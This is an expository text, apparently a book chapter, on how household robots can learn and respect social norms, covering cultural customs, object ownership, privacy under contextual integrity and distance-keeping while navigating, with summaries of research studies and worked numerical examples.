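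A robot can use a family's nationality to choose which questions to ask first, much as Bruno and colleagues' algorithm uses cultural knowledge to guide its search. If nationality turns out to be a poor guide, the family has to answer one unnecessary question. Residents should volunteer their nationality, as they did in the CARESSES trial, because a robot that guessed it from their surnames or cooking would give them no chance to refuse.

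### Customs that some residents reject

Suppose Ben's parents come to stay and expect the robot to serve the oldest person first. Ben agrees, Ana doesn't mind, and Cleo thinks it is ridiculous. The robot should ignore its cultural prior in this dispute, because the prior was evidence of what the residents might expect, and they have now told the robot what they expect. Even if 90% of similar families serve elders first, that is no reason to overrule Cleo.

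By default, the manufacturer decides which customs a robot follows, but Vishwarupe and colleagues found that designers often learn of a mismatch only when people complain or stop using the product. Letting whoever set up the robot decide would give Ben control of a custom just because he installed the app. Even a majority vote, which looks fairer, would let three people impose a custom on the one person it burdens.

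It seems better to let the decision depend on who carries the burden of the custom. Being served last makes Cleo wait an extra minute, so the adults who share the table can reasonably settle it, and the robot can serve Ben's mother first. If the custom were that daughters clear the table while the men stay seated, the burden would fall almost entirely on Cleo. The robot should then not remind her of the custom or tell her grandparents that she has ignored it, whatever the others want. It can help clear the table itself.

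## Learning who owns what and what may be done with it

A robot that clears the table after dinner may pick up Dev's mug, Cleo's headphones and a frying pan that Ana and Ben bought together. It needs to know who owns each object and what the owner, other people and the robot itself may do with it. It needs both kinds of knowledge because knowing that the mug is Dev's doesn't tell it whether it may wash the mug, and it can't follow a norm against borrowing without asking if it can't tell Dev's mug from Ana's. In the belongings task by Zhao and colleagues, the planner needs only the norm, because it is a guest in a friend's house and can assume that nothing there is its own.

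### A graph of owners and a list of rules

Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built a robot that learns who owns each object together with what may be done with it. The robot stores ownership as a graph that links every object to every person, and each link holds the probability that the person owns the object. The probabilities for one object can add up to more than 1, so the frying pan can have a 0.9 probability of being Ana's and a 0.9 probability of being Ben's. If two people claim the same object, the robot records them as joint owners.

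The norms are rules made of predicates, which are properties or relations such as having a certain colour, lying in a certain area or belonging to someone. In the system's notation, a norm against throwing away people's things is:

```
forbid trash if ownedBy any
```

Suppose a rule forbids throwing away objects that belong to someone. If the robot is 75% sure that a wallet has an owner, it assigns a probability of 0.75 that the rule forbids throwing the wallet away. The robot does not throw the wallet away if that probability is above a threshold that the user sets. A separate list holds permissions for particular objects, so the robot can learn that it may handle all of Dev's things except one pencil.

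The robot assumes it may do anything that no rule forbids. This worked for blocks on a table, but in a home the robot could throw out Cleo's diary on its first day, before it has learned a rule against doing so.

### Learning a rule from a reprimand

Suppose a robot reaches for a mug and someone says, "Don't, that's Casey's!" Tan and colleagues point out that the robot can learn three things from this: the mug is Casey's, the robot should not pick it up, and the reason is that it belongs to Casey.

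To learn a rule from examples, the robot starts with a rule that forbids the action on every object. It then adds conditions that exclude the objects people have let it act on but still cover the one someone has just told it to leave alone. If Ana stops it from throwing away Dev's magazine and Cleo's sketch but lets it throw away a leaflet, the condition "owned by anyone" fits all three cases. When a later permission contradicts a rule, the robot changes the rule to exclude the permitted cases.

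A person can also state a rule directly. The robot narrows the rule if it conflicts with earlier examples, but doesn't widen it. Tan and colleagues reason that someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" often leaves out a condition such as "while I'm using it", but would have said so if they meant everybody's belongings. This is a sensible reading, but it means that when Dev mentions a household norm, the robot will apply it only to Dev's things and will have to learn separately that it covers Cleo's.

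### Inferring an owner from an objection

If the robot already knows a norm about belongings, an objection can tell it who owns something. Tan and colleagues use Bayes' rule:

P(Dev owns it | forbidden) = P(forbidden | Dev owns it) × P(Dev owns it) / P(forbidden)

Suppose the robot picks up a mug that it thinks has a 0.3 chance of being Dev's, and Dev says "leave that". In this invented example, the norm is that the robot leaves people's own mugs alone. If the norm exists and the mug is Dev's, he objects with probability 0.8. Otherwise he objects with probability 0.1, perhaps because there is still tea in it. The effect of his objection depends on how sure the robot was of the norm:

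| Probability of the norm | Chance that Dev objects if the mug is his | Belief that the mug is his, after he objects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

In the top row, the robot is certain that nobody minds about mugs, so the objection tells it nothing about the owner.

The objection is also evidence for the norm, raising its probability from 0.5 to 0.76 in the middle row. The beliefs about the norm and the mug's owner are now linked, so if Ana confirms that the mug is Dev's, the probability of the norm rises further, to 0.89. If she says that it isn't his, the probability falls back to 0.5, because the tea would explain the objection equally well whether or not the norm holds.

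Tan and colleagues would have preferred to update the robot's beliefs about rules and owners at the same time, but they had no principled way to set the prior for the rules. As a shortcut, the robot looks for new rules if more than 10% of people's instructions conflict with its current ones. Otherwise, it keeps its rules and changes its beliefs about owners.

Their formula also leaves out who is speaking. Under a rule about things that anyone owns, an objection raises every candidate's probability by the same factor, whether Dev or Cleo makes it. The example above treats Dev's objection as evidence about Dev, which seems better for a home, although Cleo may well speak up for Dev's mug too.

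The robot needs a starting estimate, such as the 0.3 above, before anyone objects. It gets one by comparing the object with others whose owners it knows, using position, colour and the last time each person handled it. A mug on Dev's desk that he touched this morning is probably his.

### Experiments with blocks

Tan and colleagues tested the system in a simulation with 20 coloured blocks and three people. Each person owned five blocks and nobody owned the other five. There were three rules to learn: don't throw away anything that someone owns, don't pick up the second person's blocks, and don't collect red ones. The table shows how often the learned rules gave the right answer, in percent, averaged over 100 trials:

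| What the robot knew about owners | Permissions for all blocks | For half | For a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners known for certain | 99.5 | 94.5 | 78.7 |
| Owners known with 40–80% certainty | 88.9 | 84.2 | 76.1 |

A robot that assumed it could do anything would have scored 58.3%. When the robot learned the owners of half the blocks, it predicted ownership of the rest with about 90% accuracy. This was fairly easy in the simulation because each person's blocks lay close together and owners handled their own blocks a hundred times as often as other people did.

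In another test, the robot had to collect or throw away all 20 blocks, and it received a correction after each mistake. It made about 6.3 mistakes on each task. A robot that assumed everything was allowed would have made 8.75 when collecting and 15 when throwing away. After the collecting task, the robot's beliefs about owners were only 34% accurate, because the corrections named an owner only when ownership mattered to a rule. A household robot would likewise know little about who owns the objects that nobody has had a reason to mention.

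The physical test was a video demonstration of Baxter, a two-armed robot, without success rates. While clearing its workspace, Baxter tried to throw away a red object, and a user said, "No Baxter, that's mine!" Baxter correctly predicted that the other red objects were also the user's and finished the task without touching them. It later refused a second user's order to throw away one of the first user's objects. But it threw the object away when the second user claimed to be its only owner, so in a household, one person could get rid of another's mug by claiming to own it.

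### Telling owners from users

Tan and colleagues listed borrowing among the things their system could not represent. *Whose Is This?* (Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) addresses it with a system called COIN. COIN gives GPT-4o, a language model, each resident's role and occupation, a summary of who has used the object and how, and details of nearby and similar-looking objects. The model then assigns each person a separate ownership score from 0 to 1. COIN counts an object as shared if the top scores are all at least 0.8, within 0.08 of one another and at least 0.2 above the next person's.

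To decide when to ask, COIN uses conformal prediction, a method for turning scores into sets of answers with a known error rate. It uses objects with known owners to find a cut-off that a true owner's score reaches at least 80% of the time. The robot then treats everyone whose score for a new object reaches the cut-off as a possible owner, and asks a question unless their scores are very high. For shared objects, the calibration uses only the highest-scoring owner. The 80% guarantee therefore covers finding one owner, although the paper states that it covers finding all of them.

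The test used a simulated home with a father, a mother, a son and 34 objects. The table shows the percentage of objects for which each method named exactly the right owners:

| Method | All objects | Used only by the owner | Sometimes borrowed | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the last user | 58.8 | 100 | 60.0 | 11.1 |
| Choose the most frequent user | 64.7 | 100 | 73.3 | 11.1 |
| COIN | 98.8 | 98.0 | 98.7 | 100 |

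COIN's scores are misleadingly high because it asked an average of 28.4 questions about 34 objects. Without questions, its accuracy was 57.4%, lower than that of choosing the most frequent user. *Toward Ownership Understanding of Objects*, by Hashimoto, Hasegawa and colleagues, had earlier presented ActOwL, which chooses the questions expected to be most informative. In the COIN experiment, ActOwL asked 19.7 questions and reached 67.4% accuracy.

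Guessing owners from people's roles raises the same objection as guessing their customs from their nationality. In Ana's house, the model might assume that a laptop is Ben's and a saucepan is Ana's. When Hashimoto and colleagues removed information about roles and occupations, accuracy stayed at 98.5% but the number of questions rose to 33.3. A family that disliked such guesses could avoid them by answering about five more questions.

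A robot can also learn who owns what without asking. *COOL* (Huber, Hammele and Pirk, 2026) describes one that watches people over a long period, recognises the same people and objects when they reappear, and records who does what with which object. When someone asks for "my backpack", a language model uses these records to decide whether the object belongs to one person, is shared or has an unknown owner. Drinking from a mug is stronger evidence of ownership than holding it, and being near it is weak evidence.

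This method correctly answered 84% of 30 ownership questions about three hours of sitcom footage. When the researchers deliberately mixed up half of the identities, accuracy fell to 50%. They also ran the method on Spot, a four-legged robot, in an office. In each of five tasks, Spot stopped within a metre of its target in at least nine of ten runs, including when two objects looked alike and when someone had moved an object. Huber and colleagues acknowledge that the owner remains uncertain when people borrow things or handle them only briefly.

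Both systems treat similar use by several people as a sign of shared ownership, which is often wrong in a home. For example, everyone in the house may use a coffee machine that belongs only to Dev.

### Teaching through smart glasses

Much of what a robot needs to know about belongings can't be seen at all, such as whether Dev lets other people drink from his mug. Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *EgoAsk*, present a system that asks about such things while a person is handling them. The person wears smart glasses that share their view with the robot. The system then works in four steps:

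1. It picks out the most prominent object in view and looks up household tasks in which the robot might handle it.
2. A language model works out which personal facts would change what the robot does, such as who owns a cup, what they drink from it and whether others may use it. The system drops any that it already knows.
3. The model scores each remaining fact from 0 to 2 for its relevance to what the person is doing and from 0 to 2 for its usefulness. The system multiplies the two scores and asks about the fact with the highest result.
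4. It stores the answer with the person's name and any restriction, such as "only for water".

Because the scores are multiplied, a zero on either one rules a question out. The robot might never ask whether Dev lends his drill if he always uses it alone.

Eighteen people aged 19 to 33 tried three ways of teaching the robot in a laboratory set up as a home. In each round, they put away five objects. They either told the robot whatever they thought it should know, answered its questions afterwards, or answered them while tidying, which was the EgoAsk method. The order varied between participants. The ratings run from 1 to 7, and higher ones mean a greater burden:

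| | Person decides what to teach | Questions afterwards | Questions while tidying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |
| Working out what the robot still needed | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Having to recall how they handled an object | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |
| Participants who ranked it first | 2 | 5 | 11 |

Overall workload did not differ significantly. Questions from the robot clearly reduced the effort of working out what to teach, and asking during the task reduced the need to remember. The evidence that asking during the task also interrupted people more is weak, since the test across all three methods was not significant. One participant complained that the robot said it had remembered an answer without saying what it had remembered. Reading the answer back would fix this and let Dev correct a robot that had heard "Ben can use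 it" as "anyone can use it".

Hu and colleagues did not measure whether the robot's knowledge was correct. The participants only pretended to own the objects, and each taught the robot alone, so nobody could dispute a claim. In a shared house, Ana might tell the robot that a mug is hers when Dev thinks it is his.

### What an owner has allowed

Tan and colleagues note that lawyers often treat ownership as a collection of rights and duties that different people can hold. A robot should likewise record permissions for each action. Suppose Dev lets Ben use his drill but doesn't want him to lend it:

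| Action | May Ben do it? | What the robot should do if Ben asks |
|---|---|---|
| Use the drill | Yes | Bring it to him |
| Lend it to a neighbour | No | Suggest that he ask Dev |
| Throw it away | No | Refuse |

A rule that mentions only the action and the owner can't distinguish bringing the drill to Ben from bringing it to the neighbour, because both are the same action on the same object. The rule also has to include who will receive the drill and, for a loan, should include the return date. If Cleo has borrowed Ben's laptop for two weeks, she can tell the robot to leave it on her desk, but only Ben can allow the robot to give it away. Her instruction is therefore poor evidence that she owns the laptop, because an owner and a borrower would both say the same thing.

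When people own something jointly, whether the robot needs permission from one owner or all of them depends on the action. If Ana and Ben own a frying pan together, either can ask the robot to use it, but the robot should check with both before throwing it out.

A gift changes an object's owner at once, but its history of use still suggests the previous owner. If Ana gives Dev the mug she has drunk from for years, the robot should disregard her past use when judging who owns it. It should trust Ana's report of the gift more than Dev's, because she is giving something up and he gains by it. Hashimoto and colleagues leave such lasting changes of ownership to future work.

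Children often can't make every decision about the things they own. Suppose Cleo's four-year-old cousin leaves his toy digger under the sofa. The digger is his, but his parents decide whether to give it away. He may also say "mine" about every toy in the house, and a robot that accepted every claim would treat him as a joint owner of Cleo's old bear. Cleo is old enough to decide about the bear herself. If Ana asks the robot to clear out the old toys, it can put them in a box, but it should ask Cleo before throwing any away.

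Identical objects are a problem only when it matters which is which. If Ben and Dev have the same white charger and someone swaps the two while the robot is in another room, the robot may never find out, but giving each of them one charger is good enough. Identical toothbrushes need a coloured band, because each person has to get their own back.

Rubbish is difficult because knowing who owns an object doesn't tell the robot whether it may throw it away. Dev owned his can when it was full, and a robot that strictly followed a rule against throwing away owned things would leave the empty can on the table for ever. Tan and colleagues contrast an empty can with an unopened one and with a treasured photograph. The robot has to judge whether anyone still wants the object, and destroying something wanted is much worse than leaving rubbish lying around. Suppose the penalty is 50 points for the first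 mistake and 1 point for the second. With these invented penalties, the robot should throw an object away only if it is more than 98% sure that nobody wants it. If it instead puts the object in a box that the family checks before bin day, the penalty for wrongly removing something might be only 2 points, and being 67% sure is enough.

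## Keeping rooms and personal information private

A robot that carries Cleo's papers from the kitchen table to her desk respects her ownership of them. But its camera may record a letter from her doctor on the way, and the robot could later repeat the contents to Ana. To avoid this, the robot needs to know who may learn about Cleo's papers as well as who owns them.

### Entering, observing and telling

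A robot can invade someone's privacy by entering a space, by observing or recording what happens there, or by telling someone what it knows. It can make any of these mistakes without the others. It might enter Dev's room uninvited with its cameras off, or record him from the hall through his open door. Or Dev might introduce it to his girlfriend, and it might later mention her to Ben.

Many robot vacuums let their owner mark forbidden zones on a map. These zones can keep the robot out of Cleo's room, but they don't limit what it sees from the hall or what it says afterwards. They also don't protect her privacy in the kitchen, where the robot is allowed and she makes her phone calls. Even a robot that stores no video can infer from two wet mugs and an unfamiliar coat that there is a visitor.

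A robot can see that a door is closed before it enters, but it has no similar sign that a fact shouldn't be repeated. The tests also tend to focus on what a robot does more than what it says. In Zhao and colleagues' private-room task, for example, entering the room counted as a violation, but reporting what was inside did not.

### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity is a way to judge whether information flows appropriately for its context. *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity* (Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues, 2018) describes five parts of a flow: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it is passed. Changing any one of them can break a norm. For example, a patient may be willing to give medical records to a doctor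 who keeps them confidential, but not to an employer.

Suppose Ana comes home and asks the robot whether Cleo had a visitor:

| Part of the flow | In Ana's question | A change that could alter the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The robot | Ben, who met the visitor at the door |
| Recipient | Ana | Dev, or the robot's manufacturer |
| Subject | Cleo, and also the visitor | Cleo's four-year-old cousin |
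| Type of information | Whether somebody came | Who it was and what they talked about |
| Terms | Ana asks without Cleo's knowledge | Cleo has agreed that the robot may answer |

Hearing something from the robot would be different for Ana from hearing it from Ben, even if Ben could have told her the same thing. Ben is often out, forgets things and uses his judgment about what to mention, while the robot may be at home all day with a complete record. Under the theory, we ask whether a new flow of this kind serves the purposes of its context. In a family, these include keeping Cleo safe and letting her become independent, which can conflict, so the five parts help identify what is in dispute but don't settle it.

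### Surveying people's privacy norms

Apthorpe and colleagues turned the theory into a survey method:

1. They listed possible values for each part. The senders were eight smart-home devices, including a security camera and a sleep monitor. The recipients ranged from the owner's family to the police.
2. They combined these values and dropped implausible combinations, such as a refrigerator that sends its owner's heart rate. This left 3,840 flows.
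3. They divided the flows into 48 sets, each about one device and one type of information. Each participant rated 82 flows from one set, covering all the recipients and terms.
4. They averaged the ratings on a scale from −2 (completely unacceptable) to 2 (completely acceptable).

The survey cost $2,800 and took less than six hours. After excluding people who failed an attention check, Apthorpe and colleagues had answers from 1,731 American adults. The table shows how far the average rating for each condition varied between recipients:

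| Condition on the flow | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| The owner has consented | 0.58 | 1.38 |
| There is an emergency | −0.33 | 0.86 |
| The owner is notified | −0.82 | 0.40 |
| The recipient stores the information indefinitely | −1.53 | −0.87 |
| The recipient uses it for advertising | −1.51 | −1.24 |

Consent was the only condition with a positive average for every recipient. Notification was much less effective, so a robot that announces it is sending video shouldn't treat silence as agreement. A promise not to store the information made a significant difference in fewer than 10% of comparisons.

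These results are of little help with Ana's question, because the information in the survey was always about the device's owner, whereas Ana owns the robot and wants information about Cleo. Even if Ana consents to the robot reporting on Cleo, Cleo hasn't consented. Apthorpe and colleagues suggest follow-up surveys about children, spouses, roommates and guests. Only adults took part, and 78% of those who had a smart-home device had set it up themselves, so the survey mostly missed people who live with a device that someone else controls.

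In a household version, Cleo and Ana should answer the same questions. Their answers should stay separate, like their statements about vacuuming, because an average could hide a disagreement.

### A test using text

Shen, Li and Li (2025), in *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models*, tested 16 versions of ten language models on more than 400 scenarios. Their benchmark, EAPrivacy, has four tiers. It describes each scene in a formal planning language that lists objects and their positions, and also gives written accounts of sights and sounds.

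The first tier places one private object, such as a social security card, among 3 to 30 ordinary ones. On average, models identified it 64% of the time with 3 other objects and 52% with 30. They also flagged many of the ordinary objects. Fourteen of the 16 versions associated "sensitive" with danger or fragility and chose objects such as knives and glass cups. The word "sensitive" may have caused some of this confusion.

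In the second tier, the right action depends on who is present. For example, a robot may start cleaning an empty office, but not one where people are having a private meeting. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, choosing the most appropriate of three actions 59% of the time. Every reported score matches a whole number of correct answers out of 22, which suggests that this tier had only 22 multiple-choice questions. The margin of error would then be about 20 percentage points either way.

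The third tier gives the robot an instruction that conflicts with a secret. In one scenario, it learns that someone has hidden a gift among the things on a desk, and then someone else asks it to move everything. Selected results, in percent, are:

| Model | Plans that violated privacy | Permitted part of the task completed | Appropriate choice from three actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71 | 0 | 85 |
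| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74 | 18 | 91 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 78 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86 | 1 | 62 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 98 | 21 | 66 |

Two of the three actions in the last column were acceptable, so guessing would score 67%. GPT-5 always chose an acceptable action from the list, yet 78% of its own plans violated privacy. The same gap between recognising and planning appeared in the tests of norm knowledge. But the plans also completed almost none of the permitted work, so some of the failures may come from difficulty writing plans in this format.

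The fourth tier covers emergencies and other cases where a different norm should outweigh privacy. Models chose correctly between two actions 89% to 100% of the time. But GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 returned a lost letter in a way that publicly revealed its contents.

Extra reasoning often made results worse. Enabling thinking raised Qwen3-30B's violation rate in the third tier from 78% to 98%. Shen and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning can make a model focus more on the literal instruction.

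The paper also uses an older text-only test in which models write summaries and action-item lists without leaking a secret. GPT-5 and two Gemini 2.5 models leaked nothing, while GPT-4 had leaked secrets in 29% to 39% of cases. These results are encouraging about whether models disclose secrets in written tasks, but they don't show that a robot would recognise which of the day's many observations Cleo wanted to keep private.

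### A test using images and sound

*How Far Are VLMs from Privacy Awareness in the Physical World?* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces ImmersedPrivacy, a benchmark that uses simulated scenes instead of written ones. The scenes include images, video and audio from homes, offices, restaurants and public places. The benchmark tests eight models, four of them both with and without extra reasoning, which the paper counts as 12 models.

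In the first tier, models looked for a private object in scenes containing 1 to 20 objects. Five people who saw the same overview images found it almost every time and flagged little else. The models did much worse, and their results declined as scenes became more crowded. When the models could request up to two rounds of closer views, most found the object about 80% of the time, although several still flagged many harmless things.

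This improvement creates a privacy problem for a household robot, because the closest views come from about 30 cm, where text is generally legible. A robot that checked Cleo's papers this way would read them before it knew whether it should.

The first tier of both benchmarks also treats privacy as a property of the object. Wang and colleagues' list includes a shopping receipt and a book someone likes. According to contextual integrity, however, whether Ana may see a receipt depends on whose it is and how it reached her.

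In the second tier, the best model, Qwen3.5, chose the most appropriate action 65% of the time. When the task was to bring a resident water, nine out of ten models spoke to the resident even when the resident was on a call. Some stronger models made the opposite mistake and knocked at an empty office or postponed cleaning it. The correct answers rely on ratings that people gave to written versions of the scenes, so nobody rated the images.

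The third tier again involves a secret and a conflicting request. A model sees three objects and must select every one it may pick up, which is always two. Gemini 3.1 Pro selected exactly the right two 51% of the time. Most other models scored below 30%, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 15%, about the same as guessing. Gemini 3 Flash and one other model selected all three in more than half of cases.

A robot can make the correct selection and still reveal private information. In one scenario, Alice has hidden an anniversary gift in a box, and Charlie asks the robot to move everything on the desk. One model rightly left the box in place and, because the prompt asked for reasons, explained that it contained an engraved watch. If the robot gave Charlie that explanation, it would reveal the secret. The benchmark scores only the selection, and it doesn't let the robot ask Alice what to do.

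The *Robot Values* benchmark (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested ten VLMs on household scenes in which each available action favoured a different value. By default, the models tended to choose safety or fitting in with people's routines over privacy. When prompted to prioritise a value other than their default choice, they did so only 13% to 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for guessing. These rates cover all values, not just privacy, and the models were small, so a larger planner may follow such prompts better.

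### What images change

Wang and colleagues compared text and images directly by presenting the same first-tier scenes in both forms. The table shows results for scenes with 15 objects, exactly one of which was private:

| Model | Text: private object found | Text: objects flagged | Images: private object found | Images: objects flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no thinking | 92% | 2.8 | 64% | 1.0 |
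| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no thinking | 82% | 3.2 | 38% | 0.9 |
| Qwen3.5 | 60% | 1.9 | 30% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Flash | 74% | 8.0 | 0% | 0.2 |

Models found the social security card more often in text, partly because a label identified it. A real camera doesn't supply such labels. However, the models also flagged more harmless objects in text. A text-only test can therefore overestimate both a robot's ability to notice private things and how often it will be too cautious.

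Wang and colleagues also argue that clutter is a bigger problem in images, but their comparison doesn't support this for these four models. When scenes went from 5 to 15 objects, the share found in images stayed the same for two models, rose six points for one and fell four for the other. The evidence for an effect of clutter comes from the wider test with 1 to 20 objects.

A separate test used images to help explain why models fail. Models first listed everything they saw in close-up views and then said which objects were private. Gemini 3.1 Pro left the private object off its first list in 30% to 34% of cases, a problem that a better camera might reduce. Qwen3-Omni-Flash usually listed the object, but in 28% to 38% of all cases it then failed to call it private, so it needs to get better at judging which objects are private.

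Sound seems to matter less. When Wang and colleagues replaced recordings with written descriptions, most scores changed only slightly, so errors in recognizing sounds don't explain most of the failures.

### Privacy between household members

Neither benchmark tests whether the robot should answer Ana. *Snitches Get Unplugged* (2024), by Levinson, Nippert-Eng and colleagues, is about adolescents' views of home robots and concludes that their privacy concerns depend on relationships. Han and colleagues cite it among studies in which such concerns affected people's willingness to interact with a robot. As the title suggests, a teenager might unplug a robot that reports on her.

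Ana is responsible for her daughter Cleo and may need to know that she got home safely, while the manufacturer has no such reason to know. But that responsibility doesn't entitle Ana to a transcript of Cleo's conversations. Ana has even less claim to information about Dev, an adult lodger, although she owns the house. The visitor also has a claim to privacy, and may not know that the robot keeps records.

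The family should agree in advance on what the robot will tell parents. It might confirm that Cleo is home but leave her to say who came round. Cleo should know about this arrangement before it starts, and the robot should follow it whether Ana or Ben asks.

If the robot declines to answer, it must do so consistently. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 30% chance that Cleo had a visitor, and the robot says "no" on days without one but "ask Cleo" on days with one. Ana then learns the truth as soon as she hears "ask Cleo". More generally, if the robot always declines when there was a visitor and declines with probability r when there wasn't, then:

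P(visitor | robot declines) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7r)

If the robot refuses to answer on half the days when Cleo was alone (r = 0.5), a refusal raises the probability that she had company from 0.3 to 0.46. The probability stays at 0.3 only if r is 1, so the robot has to say "ask Cleo" even on days when she was alone. This protects her without requiring the robot to lie.

### What product controls can express

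A manufacturer can build some of these norms into a robot's settings. Each type of control covers only part of an information flow:

| Control | Norm it can express | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted zone | Stay out of Cleo's room | What the robot sees from the hall |
| Camera or microphone switch | Don't record during dinner | What the robot already knows |
| Blurred faces | Don't show a remote viewer who is present | Recognisable voices, clothes and belongings |
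| Limit on storage | Delete video after a day | Who may watch or ask about it before then |
| Approval for a remote operator | Let nobody outside see in unless a resident agrees | Whether the other residents agree |

A zone with a schedule could also express a norm about night-time, but it couldn't express "come in if Dev says so" unless Dev could change the setting himself. A single "private mode" for the whole house might stop the robot from recording Cleo's phone call, but also from remembering where Ben left his keys, which Ben wanted it to do.

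Remote operation needs particular care because it lets another person see inside the home. An operator who takes control to help the robot fold laundry may see Cleo's clothes, a prescription on the shelf and anyone who walks past. If only Ana's account can approve the session, Ana consents on everyone's behalf. A better system would notify everyone at home before the session starts, show clearly when someone is watching, and let any resident end it. It could also limit the operator's view to the laundry basket.

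To express the norm about Cleo's visitors, the robot needs a permission that names the subject, the recipient, the type of information and the terms, with the robot as sender. For example, the robot may tell Ana or Ben that Cleo is home when they ask, but may tell them about her visitors only if she agrees. The software that writes the robot's replies must check this permission before the robot speaks, because a map cannot stop the robot from answering Ana in the hall.

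## Moving around people in the home

When a robot meets Dev in the hall, it has to choose how close to pass him, how fast, on which side, and whether to give way. Some of these choices depend on norms that the whole household shares, and others on what one person finds comfortable. Because Dev is walking towards it, the robot also has much less time to decide than it does with a question about ownership.

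### Distance zones

Edward Hall, the anthropologist who divided cultures into close and distant ones, also described four zones around a person. They remain the usual starting point in proxemics, the study of the distances people keep:

| Zone | Distance | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate | Up to 0.45 m | Comforting, whispering |
| Personal | 0.45 to 1.2 m | Talking with friends and family |
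| Social | 1.2 to 3.6 m | Dealing with strangers and colleagues |
| Public | Beyond 3.6 m | Addressing an audience |

Hall was describing how people, mostly middle-class Americans, approach each other. In *Close Encounters* (2005), Walters and colleagues had adults meet a mechanical-looking robot for the first time. Only a small majority preferred the personal zone, which Hall associated with friends. In *Influences on Proxemic Behaviors in Human-Robot Interaction* (2009), Takayama and Pantofaru found that people who had owned pets or had experience with robots kept less distance from a robot.

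In *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bu, Tsai and colleagues, 2025), a hidden operator drove a rubbish bin on wheels towards people in a university café 106 times, sometimes deliberately from behind or into the middle of a conversation. People most often glanced at the robot when it was about 1.2 m away, which is Hall's boundary between the personal and social zones. This is weak support for a rule of keeping 1.2 m away, because a glance shows only that someone has noticed the robot. In 42 of the 106 encounters, people put rubbish in the bin, so they were happy to have it within arm's reach.

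### Posture, activity, speed and direction

The right distance also depends on what the person and the robot are doing. In *How May I Serve You?* (2006), Dautenhahn and colleagues had a robot bring seated people an object they had asked for. Most of them disliked a frontal approach and preferred the robot to come from the left or right, probably in part because a seated person can't easily step aside. A standing person may prefer to see the robot coming, and an approach from directly behind can startle anyone.

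Activity can matter more than posture. Ben needs extra room when he is carrying a hot pan and can't look down to see the robot. Cleo may not mind the robot passing 0.6 m behind her chair while she plays a game, but she may object if it stops 2 m away and points its camera at her.

Speed and distance have to be considered together. *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (Bae, Han and colleagues, 2026) divides the robot's speed by its distance from the obstacle. By this measure, passing Ben at 0.4 m/s with a gap of 0.5 m is equivalent to passing him at 0.8 m/s with a gap of 1 m. A robot that has to come close can therefore partly compensate by slowing down.

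### A cost field around each person

A planner can't use the zones directly, because it needs a cost for every point on the floor. The usual solution is a bell-shaped hill of cost centred on each person and stretched in the direction they are facing or walking. This is an asymmetric Gaussian:

cost = A × exp(−(u² / 2σᵤ² + s² / 2σₛ²))

Here u is the point's distance in front of the person, negative if it is behind, and s is its distance to the side. A is the peak cost. The widths σ control how quickly the cost falls with distance, and σᵤ has a larger value in front of the person than behind.

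Suppose Ben is walking at 1 m/s. With an invented height of 10 and widths of 1.2 m in front, 0.6 m to the side and 0.5 m behind, the costs are:

| Distance from Ben | In front | To the side | Behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 9.2 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| 1 m | 7.1 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 2 m | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The planner adds up these costs along each possible path, adds a cost for the path's length, and chooses the path with the lowest total. The designer can make the front width grow with Ben's speed, so the robot keeps out of his way when he hurries and can come closer when he stands still.

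The formula assigns a low penalty to passing close behind people. This makes sense for avoiding collisions, but people are least likely to see the robot there. A designer who wants to avoid startling people has to add another penalty for being out of sight. The formula also doesn't account for what people are doing. If Ana and Ben are talking 3 m apart, the penalty between them is lowest at the midpoint, so the planner may send the robot through their conversation.

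### Learning the costs from people's paths

Someone has to choose the height and widths of the hill, and how they compare with the cost of a longer walk. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates such values from the paths that people take. The designer lists features of a path, such as its length, and the method finds a weight for each one. A common version uses the formula with which Scobee and Sastry explained detours, but splits the cost of a path into weighted features:

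P(path) = exp(−Σ wₖ fₖ(path)) / Z

Here fₖ is the amount of feature k on the path, wₖ is its weight, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Scobee and Sastry's method looks for places that are forbidden, while this one looks for prices. The learner adjusts each weight repeatedly:

new wₖ = old wₖ + α × (average fₖ that the model predicts − average fₖ on the real paths)

The step size α controls how fast the weights change. If the model predicts more of a feature than people's paths contain, people must dislike it more than its weight reflects, so the weight goes up. Learning stops when the predicted and real averages match.

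Suppose the direct way to the garden door is 4 m long and runs between the two armchairs where Ana and Ben sit, while the way round the sofa is 6 m. In this invented example, people take the direct way 73% of the time when the chairs are empty. That fits a weight of 0.5 per metre, because exp(−2) / (exp(−2) + exp(−3)) = 0.73. When Ana and Ben are talking, people take it only 10% of the time. With α set to 1, the weight on passing between people who are talking changes as follows:

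| Stage | Weight | Predicted share who pass between them |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.73 |
| After one update | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| After two updates | 1.12 | 0.47 |
| When learning stops | 3.20 | 0.10 |

At the final weight, passing through the conversation carries the same penalty as travelling an extra 6.4 m. A robot using these weights would normally go round the sofa, but it would cut through the conversation if going round added 10 m.

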